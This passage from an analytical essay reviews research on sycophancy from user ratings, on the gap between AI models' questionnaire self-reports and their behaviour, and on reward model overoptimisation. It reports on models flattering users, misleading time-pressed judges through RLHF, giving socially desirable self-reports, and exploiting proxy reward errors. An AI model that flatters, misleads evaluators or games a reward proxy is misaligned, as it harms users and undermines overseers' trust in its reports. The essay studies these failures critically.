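The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

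Sycophantic replies made participants surer that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chats. They also made participants less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% in the same order. Neither a machine-like tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI significantly weakened these effects. The effects were stronger among people who regarded the adviser as objective.

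Even so, participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The 2025 version gives figures for one of the experiments with imagined disputes and for the live chats. Rated quality was 9% higher in both, or about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chats. This difference is modest, but it is enough to influence training if it is consistent.

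This is the strongest evidence that ratings and benefit can move in opposite directions, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. It is less conclusive about the harm than about the ratings. No outsider had judged the real conflicts in the live chats, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants who became more confident may have been right. The imagined disputes had a community verdict, but participants had nothing at stake in them. All three experiments measured intentions straight after a single exchange, and Cheng and colleagues didn't follow participants to see who apologised or what they thought of the advice a month later.

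### Are human preferences the source of sycophancy?

Researchers suspected well before the GPT-4o update that human judges teach models to flatter. The best-known early study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). As summarised in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), it found that training on human preferences made models more inclined to praise texts the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. The bias in praise also grew when a reward model picked the best of several answers. A likely reason is that people often prefer answers that agree with them, even if they don't want a sycophantic assistant.

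In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), training on human approval made a model better at convincing people with limited time that its answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. This can happen even when judges don't enjoy flattery, because they can't check everything.

Papadatos and Freedman also found a result that doesn't fit this account. They had models comment on poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem. Starling-LM, an open model, commented more positively on 70% of poems when told the user liked them and on 7% when told the user disliked them. But it was only slightly more sycophantic than the original model it was trained from. When the researchers used Starling-LM's reward model, Starling-RM, to pick the best of up to 32 answers from the original model, sycophancy fell as the number of answers grew. A larger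 reward model, UltraRM, increased sycophancy in the same test.

Starling-RM was trained only on preferences that a language model produced, while UltraRM's data included human ones, so human judges could be the source of the preference for sycophancy. But the language model behind Starling-RM's data was itself prone to sycophancy, and UltraRM is nearly twice as large, so Starling-RM may have been too small to learn that preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) objects that most evidence on this subject is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. Starling-RM's two results illustrate the difficulty, since sycophancy rose slightly under reinforcement learning and fell when the reward model was used only to pick answers.

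Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took three collections of human choices between answers and had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, and Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of an open website. The gap in the table below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user's claim, minus the percentage in which they preferred the answer that agreed less.

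| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap, low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| Gap, high stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Agreement had only a small overall advantage, and in all three collections the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When a factual claim is valid, preferring agreement with it mostly means preferring correct answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people generally like flattery and so teach it to models.

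Chatbot Arena, however, is the collection closest to live user ratings, and its results are the least reassuring. Its voters strongly preferred agreement when the user's moral claim was invalid, especially when the stakes were high. Crowdworkers and annotators didn't follow this pattern. The figure of 23.4 may rest on only slightly more than 100 comparisons, since the researchers report any category above that number. The margin of error would then be about 13 points either way. The researchers also didn't train a model on these preferences, so they didn't measure how much sycophancy would result.

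A model can also learn sycophancy without human judges. The same team trained a small Llama model using a language model as the judge, with grading rules for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony, written by another model, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". When the rules emphasised a value, 39.9% of the trained model's test answers agreed with the user inappropriately, compared with 36.9% when the rules emphasised its opposite. The effect is small, given that the team chose the values because they tend to reward agreement.

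Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain why earlier studies had traced sycophancy to different stages of training. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, from freshly pretrained to released, and separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The lead of the model's own answer a over another option x is

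lead = log p(a) − log p(x)

The push is the amount by which a remark such as "I think the answer is B" reduces this lead. The answer can change to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose the push is 2. A pretrained model that gives its answer a probability of 0.6 and x a probability of 0.2 has a lead of 1.1, so it changes its answer. A later version with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01 has a lead of 4.6 and keeps its answer, although the remark reduced its lead by the same amount. Anyone who counts only changed answers would conclude that training had made the model less sycophantic.

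By this measure, pretrained models already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But when the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three pretrained models that kept to the answer format mostly stood by their answers. The fine-tuned models built from them gave way more often, at every level of certainty. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

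A developer who stopped using human preferences would therefore still have a sycophancy problem. Yao and colleagues didn't set out to test how much live ratings add to it. Their main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, and these experiments can't show which part of each training recipe produced the sycophancy.

### Who rates, and when

Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do aren't a random sample. Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations with Claude may over-represent problematic ones.

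The sample also changes over time. Among the rated Claude conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Conversations on the riskiest subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so a change of subject can't fully explain the increase. The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months, which suggests the new models weren't the only cause. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have become more vulnerable as a group.

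Better models could produce the same trend even if their personal advice stayed the same. Suppose that in one month 900 people rate a conversation because of a technical failure and 100 because of personal advice. If a better model cuts the technical failures by two thirds, personal advice rises from 10% to 25% of the ratings. A reward model trained on the newer ratings would then learn more from conversations about personal advice, where users' approval is a poor guide to what benefits them.

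A new version of a model also affects who stays to rate it. Participants in the *Science* experiments were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot. Suppose half of an app's users like flattery and half don't, and after an update that makes the model more flattering, 95% of those who like it and 90% of those who don't stay each week. If nobody new joins, after six months about 80% of the remaining users will be people who like flattery. Their ratings will make the update look like a success, and training on those ratings will make the model even more flattering.

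A chatbot with memory stores more information about users who stay longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The users in this test were artificial and the profiles unusually explicit, but the result suggests that a chatbot could become more agreeable as it stores more about its users, even without retraining. Ratings from long-standing users would then reflect more agreeable conversations than ratings from new users.

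Ratings of personal advice, like Cursor's feedback on code, can come before any faults appear. If someone gives a draft message a thumbs-up, sends it and loses a friend, the thumbs-up stays unless they change it. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, partly because people don't return to report it. Ratings that users give after learning the outcome would be less prone to this error.

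### What long-term data would settle

OpenAI plans to give weight to long-term satisfaction, and Meta uses retention. Both measure approval over a longer period, but neither measures whether the user is better off.

Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues (both 2025), and report that neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. The trials don't show whether training an AI on ratings makes the effect of these conversations on well-being better or worse.

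A company could test this by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether user ratings were part of the reward. It would randomly assign users to one version for several months, then follow up with everyone, including those who had stopped using the app. The follow-up would have to cover users' lives outside the chat, such as whether their beliefs turned out to be accurate, whether they regretted decisions made on the model's advice, and how their relationships were going. If the version trained on ratings got more thumbs-up and its users did at least as well as the others, the main objection to ratings would be much weaker. If its users did worse, the extra thumbs-up would not be a reason to prefer that version.

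A developer could use the same data to see where ratings are trustworthy, by comparing them with what happened later in each subject. Ratings may well track what is good for the user when the subject is code that works or fails the same day, but not when it is advice about a marriage.

The trial would need to be large, because visible harm is rare. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of Claude conversations. Each group would need about 160,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 0.072% at the usual 5% significance level, and more if many conversations came from the same people. A company with millions of users could collect that many quickly, but following up with the people who had those conversations would cost far more than counting their clicks.

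The company would also have to decide beforehand which outcomes count as good. Cheng and colleagues treat a weaker wish to repair a relationship as a harm, but someone who has left an abusive partner may be better off without a reconciliation. Sharma and colleagues prefer to judge actions by the user's own values. This avoids imposing a standard on users, but their values are hard to observe. Asking users whether they regret what they did will also miss those who never discover that they were misled, so someone else would have to check at least their factual beliefs.

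## Do questionnaire answers predict what a model does?

To find out whether ratings serve users, a developer has to learn what later happened to those users. Questionnaire answers are easier to check, because the developer can give the model a task and compare its behavior with its answers. Four recent studies did this and found that models mostly don't behave as their answers suggest, partly because a model can answer yes for many reasons other than having the trait.

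### What else can produce a Yes

If a questionnaire has ten statements about kindness and the wanted answer to each is Yes, a model that always says Yes scores 100%. If five of the statements are reversed so that the wanted answer is No, the same model scores 50%, as does a model that always says No and, on average, one that answers at random. Reversing half the items removes the false high score but doesn't show what the model is like.

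It also doesn't detect a model that always picks the nicer-sounding answer. That model scores 100% on both versions, because the nicer-sounding answer to a statement about enjoying arguments is No.

Reversed items are more informative when they are scored separately from ordinary ones. If t is the model's true score and b is its bias towards agreeing, the ordinary items give t + b and the reversed items give t − b. A model with 0.8 on the ordinary items and 0.4 on the reversed ones would have a true score of 0.6 and a bias of 0.2. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) applied this kind of calculation to 56 models and concluded that response bias explains their apparent consistency better than any underlying trait. Trouble with the word "not" wasn't the cause, since leaving out reversed items that contain a negation on a 300-item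 Big Five test changed the correlations between ordinary and reversed items by at most 0.08.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models' answers to reversed items differ systematically from people's. Contreras, whose study is discussed below, reports that the same group measured an "agree bias" of up to 1.5 scale points in three models. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) found that all 15 models it tested for consistency had trouble answering consistently when a question was negated. It also pointed out that a model that always answers positively will do well on some other consistency checks, such as whether its answer stays the same when the options are reordered.

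Models can also be biased against agreeing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. Asked to choose between two labels for an English passage, GPT-4o picked the first in 63% of cases. When asked whether the first label applied, it said Yes in 37%. When asked whether it disagreed that the label applied, it said No, which also accepts the label, in 43%.

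Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" in English, whatever it means. But if GPT-4o had been consistent, it would have said No to the "disagree" question in 63% of cases, and all five models said No to it less often than their own choice of labels implied. A tendency to reject whatever the question proposes would fit these figures at least as well. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern, and the test used legal passages rather than personality items. Still, a developer who assumes that models tend to agree may correct a score in the wrong direction.

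### Order, wording and setting

The order of the options matters too. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for language models, describes one study in which reordering the options significantly changed the scores of nearly all the models. In another study, reordering made little difference to scores on TRAIT, a personality test designed for language models, so a better test can reduce the problem. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), models answered the same questions under three prompts that meant the same thing, and a single model's scores differed significantly between prompts.

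Personality scores can be repeatable and still depend on the setting. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), they hardly varied over five trials under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or described an event. The shifts were limited for models used on their own but larger for AutoGen, a framework in which several model-based agents work together. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations.

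Scores can also stay nearly the same when behaviour changes. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play characters in long conversations. For characters meant to show a trait strongly, the self-reported score rose by only 0.20 points between the 6th and 18th turns, but observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the character.

### Answers that sound good

Models, like people, tend to give socially desirable answers on personality tests. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each Big Five trait as the number of questions in a prompt grew. Given as few as five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey with over 90% accuracy. Telling a model that it was taking a personality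 survey shifted its answers even when the prompt contained only one question. Contreras reports that the largest shift was 1.2 standard deviations and that more capable models shifted more.

Developers usually ask yes/no questions one at a time, which should prevent signs of a test from building up over many questions. This won't help if a single statement, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect", already sounds like a test item.

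The bias toward socially desirable answers is a particular problem for training because developers mostly want socially desirable traits. A high score for kindness, for example, could come from a kind model or from one that has learned which answers people approve of. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) compares this to sycophancy, since a model may give questionnaire answers that society would like just as it may give a user the answer that user would like. The paper's remedy is to have the model choose between equally desirable statements.

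### Has the model seen the test?

Published questionnaires are widely available online, so models' pretraining data may include them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. When given an item's number and the name of the test and asked to write out the item, the models produced text that was on average no closer to the real item than a general description of the trait was (a similarity of 0.31, against 0.32 for the description). GPT-5 reached 0.56. It also filled in an item's missing keyword 79% of the time, compared with 39% for the average model.

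Models were far better at identifying which trait each item measures, with an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.94, compared with about 0.2 for guessing among five traits. When a prompt asked for an answer that would earn a given score, GPT-5 missed by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

The team treats all of these results as signs of contamination. Recall of exact keywords is good evidence for that, but a model that understands English could work out that "reserved" concerns extraversion without having seen the test. The experiment also didn't show that prior exposure changes the answers a model gives when nobody requests a particular score. It showed that leading models can already produce whatever score they're asked for, so they wouldn't have to learn how to get a score that training rewards.

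### Asking can change the state

Asking a model about its state may also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models with up to 27 billion parameters rate their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9 during conversations. They compared the ratings with probes, which estimate a state from the model's internal activations. Pushing the activations in a probe's direction changed what the model wrote in the expected way, so the probes seem to capture something real.

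The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Where the relationship was significant and positive, a probe reading taken before the question explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the rating, compared with 13.6% for a reading taken after it. The question shifted the probe reading by about three standard deviations, and an unrelated question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much. A rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 cases. These were numeric ratings of passing states, but asking a yes/no question may also shift the model's state before it answers.

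### Broad traits and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 instruction-trained models a Big Five test and a questionnaire on self-regulation, then compared the scores with behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology:

- For risk-taking, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards win points and bad ones lose them.
- For social bias, it paired names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
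- For honesty, it stated its confidence in factual answers and later reviewed it, so the researchers could compare confidence with accuracy and check whether it held steady.
- For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

Research on people gave the expected direction of each link between a trait and a task. Extraverts, for instance, should take more risks. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction. If the scores had nothing to do with behaviour, about 5% of links would be significant by chance, so 24% suggests some relation. But a developer who relied on the expected direction of a significant link to predict behaviour would be right about as often as with a coin toss. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

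The team then prompted the models to adopt an agreeable persona and tested how well each score predicted whether the persona was on. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was on by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03. These are overall figures for three ways of writing the persona. Sycophancy showed a significant effect with one of them, but its coefficient was at most 0.32. A persona with strong self-regulation likewise changed the self-reports but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

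An agreeable person isn't necessarily a sycophant, so the weak link between agreeableness and sycophancy doesn't by itself show that the questionnaire failed. More generally, the Big Five describe how people differ, and language models may differ from each other in quite different ways.

### A questionnaire written for language models

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) addressed this objection by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers to the 240 direct statements fell into five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire had excellent internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for every trait.

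The models also answered 20 ordinary user requests five times each, which gave 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three language models acting as judges rated all of them. The table shows how closely the questionnaire answers, the panel's ratings and the judges' ratings agreed on how the models differ.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
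|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The mean correlation between self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because people and judge models largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the self-reports were unrelated to those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

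Verbosity came closest to showing a link between a model's questionnaire answers and what it does, but the interval includes zero. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted the number of words in a model's replies (0.12).

With only 25 models, each correlation is imprecise, and people's ratings were only moderately reliable. After correcting for that unreliability, the correlations for four of the five traits were still between −0.18 and 0.26. The 20 requests may also have given the models little chance to show some traits.

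The models' rankings also depended on the question format. Contreras's other 60 items described a situation and offered four possible responses. Rankings on these items were almost uncorrelated with rankings on direct statements about the same subjects (mean correlation −0.07).

### What models recommend and what they advise

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched the behaviour they tested more closely to the questionnaire items. They took statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from published questionnaires and reworded them as advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became advice to do this when upset at someone. They then turned each statement into situational judgment tests, which describe a situation and two possible actions, one in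 line with the statement and one against it.

In one test, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The model answers in its own words but must choose one action, and a judge model identifies which one. Three people checked every test, and ten more chose the action they preferred. That left 2,262 tests for 25 models.

The comparison with self-reports used only tests on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that a model wouldn't choose an action merely because it was obviously right. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Self-reports also often failed to predict where a model would rank among the others.

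The ranking result is the more convincing of the two, because a midpoint on a rating scale isn't equivalent to a 50% rate of impulsive advice. A model's report that it favours thinking before acting can be accurate even if it recommends boldness in slightly more than half of a set of close calls. Random behaviour can't explain the mismatch between the models' self-reports and their advice, since even where people were evenly divided, a model's repeated answers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average.

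### Intentions instead of traits

The best evidence for questionnaires comes from *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), by much of the team that wrote *The Personality Illusion*. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues point out that broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Stated intentions do better, at about 0.47. So they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it saw itself as cautious.

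Researchers tested 11 models on tasks measuring risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Each model answered a questionnaire about one of two opposite policies, such as keeping to its own judgment or deferring when unsure, and then did the task without being told to be consistent. The researchers repeated this under different settings, about 54 times per model and task, and calculated the correlation between questionnaire answers and task behavior within each model. They then ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

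| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

(The honesty row uses attitudes, and the others use intentions.)

Within one conversation, specific questions predicted a model's behaviour about as well as they predict a person's. No Big Five trait had a correlation above 0.07 with honesty, sycophancy or risk-taking.

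Self-reported sycophancy no longer predicted behaviour when the models were given the task in a new conversation. Their self-reports stayed fairly stable, but their behaviour changed. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 almost never gave way to another person's opinion when the questionnaire was still in view, but did so most of the time in a new conversation. The questionnaire had worked as an instruction. A developer who tested for sycophancy straight after the questionnaire would have found these models independent, but users would not see that behaviour because their conversations don't include the questionnaire.

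The link for implicit bias survived, but in the opposite direction from what a developer would hope. When a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, its word associations were more stereotyped. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training changes what models say about bias more than it changes their associations. The score can still help predict how stereotyped a model's associations are, but it would be wrong to read a stronger stated intention as a sign of less bias.

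Honesty is the clearest success, though the team calls it provisional because its two policies weren't true opposites and the team couldn't do one of the checks cleanly. The average also didn't hold for every model. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link overall between answers and behavior in separate conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's link was negative (−0.53) even within one conversation. A developer can't assume that a questionnaire validated on one model works for another, even from the same company. The team also warns that its results may not hold for later versions.

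Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable across conversations, but it did not create any of the missing links between self-reports and behavior, and it weakened the link for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38.

### Why the studies disagree

The breadth of the questions explains part of the difference. In people, broad traits such as extraversion rarely correlate with behavior above 0.20, so a correlation of 0.09 looks less bad by comparison. But Contreras asked about much narrower habits, such as adding disclaimers, and averaged over many replies, which should have made a real link easier to see.

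Shared context also explains some of the agreement between questionnaire answers and behavior. When Serapio-García and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with generated social media posts, both prompts contained the same character description. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that designs like this can't separate lasting tendencies from the effect of the prompt. Users of a deployed chatbot don't see the questionnaire, so the results that matter to a developer are those from separate conversations.

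The studies also compare different things. Contreras and Taubenfeld et al. asked whether models that describe themselves differently also behave differently, which a developer needs to know when choosing between models. The correlations from Kocielnik et al. are for one model under varying conditions, which is closer to the situation of a developer adjusting a single model. The evidence on choosing between models conflicts. Kocielnik et al. report that differences in self-report between their models went with differences in behaviour, and they consider questionnaires useful for selection. Contreras found almost no such relation, using a different questionnaire and ratings of ordinary replies instead of scored tasks.

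### Models trained on the items

These four studies tested existing models, sometimes with added prompts. None trained a model on its questionnaire, so their correlations can't show what such training would do. It could break even the link for honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues think that a model's earlier training produces both its stated attitude and its behaviour. If so, further training on the statement alone could change what the model says about its confidence without making that confidence better founded.

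In an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, training on A/B items often changed free-form answers too, though unevenly. This is the closest thing to direct evidence. The weak correlations in existing models might have suggested that free-form answers would not change at all.

GPT-4 rated those answers, and Contreras's results give a reason to check such ratings against people's. For responsiveness, judge models' ratings agreed with self-reports much more than people's ratings did (0.53 against 0.18), and the link remained after controlling for reply length and formatting. That difference was found for only one trait and was barely significant (p = 0.04). If it is real, a developer could train a model on questionnaire items and see an improvement in a judge model's ratings, yet people might find the chatbot no more helpful.

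The free-form answers in Panickssery and colleagues' experiment were also replies to questions about the behaviour, so they don't show what a model trained on the items would do in a task that doesn't mention that behaviour.

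## How far can a proxy be pushed before the real goal suffers?

Suppose a proxy score is an answer's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected true quality of 1.5, because on average half of its score is luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the general rule:

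expected quality = score · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error has three times the variance of quality, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of only 0.75. Even so, an answer that scores 6 is on average twice as good as one that scores 3. Random error of this kind wastes effort, but a developer who selects for higher scores still gets better answers, so it cannot by itself explain why further training makes a model worse.

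### Why an early correlation can mislead

When pushing a proxy harms the real goal, the usual cause is an error that depends on the kind of answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the score is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only answers within one point of the mean get a random error, which has a standard deviation of 2.

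This score is unbiased at every level of quality, and its correlation with quality is 0.52. Yet average quality is 0.74 among answers that score at least 1 and only 0.34 among those that score at least 3. The average falls because excellent answers are so rare that, among answers scoring at least 3, middling ones that scored high by luck outnumber them 37 to one.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when selection turns harmful on tasks with right and wrong answers. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. This helps at first and then backfires if right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. When both sets of scores are normally distributed, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

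n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²))

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates. If it is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7, though the formula is crude for numbers that small. An ordinary accuracy test would barely distinguish the two proxies, since a right answer outscores a wrong one in 73% of pairs under the first proxy and 71% under the second.

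Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it moves a model towards answers whose proxy scores are too high. The heart predictor closely matched live hearts, for example, but the chatbots in that comparison had not been trained to earn hearts.

### Measuring the turning point

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, published the founding measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of the pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

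The gold score rose and later fell. The researchers describe its path in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a sets how quickly the gold score rises, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at d = 2.5, 1.25 above its starting value, and falls back to that value at d = 5. The KL divergence, d², is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 candidates and falling back to the starting value takes about 200 billion. An app that picks the best of four replies, as Chai's did, would reach only d = 0.8.

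Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update builds on the last. Its curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a small change in b moves the peak a long way. With a = 1, the peak is at about 55 when b = 0.2 and about 20 when b = 0.25. These values don't show that reinforcement learning is safer, since a and b differ between the methods and reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same gain.

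Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy hardly beat chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though the researchers tested only these two sizes.

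Overoptimization also occurs in methods that drop the reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

The experiment treats the gold model's scores as correct, so these curves show how far a reward model departs from the judgments it was trained on. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that those judgments may also differ from what people want, which their experiment can't measure. That may be the larger problem with user ratings. At Meta, hearts were an imperfect sign of a useful answer, no matter how well the predictor forecast them.

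If a developer splits training into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh ratings for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b · d · log k, as long as a and b stay the same. With a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 10, four rounds raise the gold score from 5.4 to 8.2. Frequent retraining like Cursor's should have this benefit. But if users rate flattery highly, a new reward model trained on their ratings will reward it too.

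### How much training the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a developer should train on a given amount of data. In their simplified model, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, and the model risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the logarithm, so they justify only about 2.3 more KL divergence.

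The team tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, while M explained 57%. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

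Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual reinforcement learning for later work. Their formula also counts comparisons between answers, while a heart or a thumbs-up rates a single answer. Even so, collecting ten times as many ratings probably won't make it safe for a company to train ten times as much.

### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

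Suppose an answer scores above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion answers. If training raises that to once in a thousand, the average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of 50. If the huge scores are errors, users gain nothing, because the other 999 answers in every thousand are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

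They also prove that relaxing the penalty can raise true quality as far as the developer likes if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They think reward models violate the independence condition in practice, and suggest that this is why the gold score fell in the OpenAI experiments, even though the reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed. In one test, they searched for token strings that the reward model Starling-RM would score highly. Using the best string for 1% of a chatbot's answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every string, so more extreme scores may exist.

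A heart predictor's output and a questionnaire score both lie between 0 and 1, so no single answer can receive a very large reward. A developer who trains on log P(Yes) − log P(No) instead loses this protection, because that difference has no upper limit.

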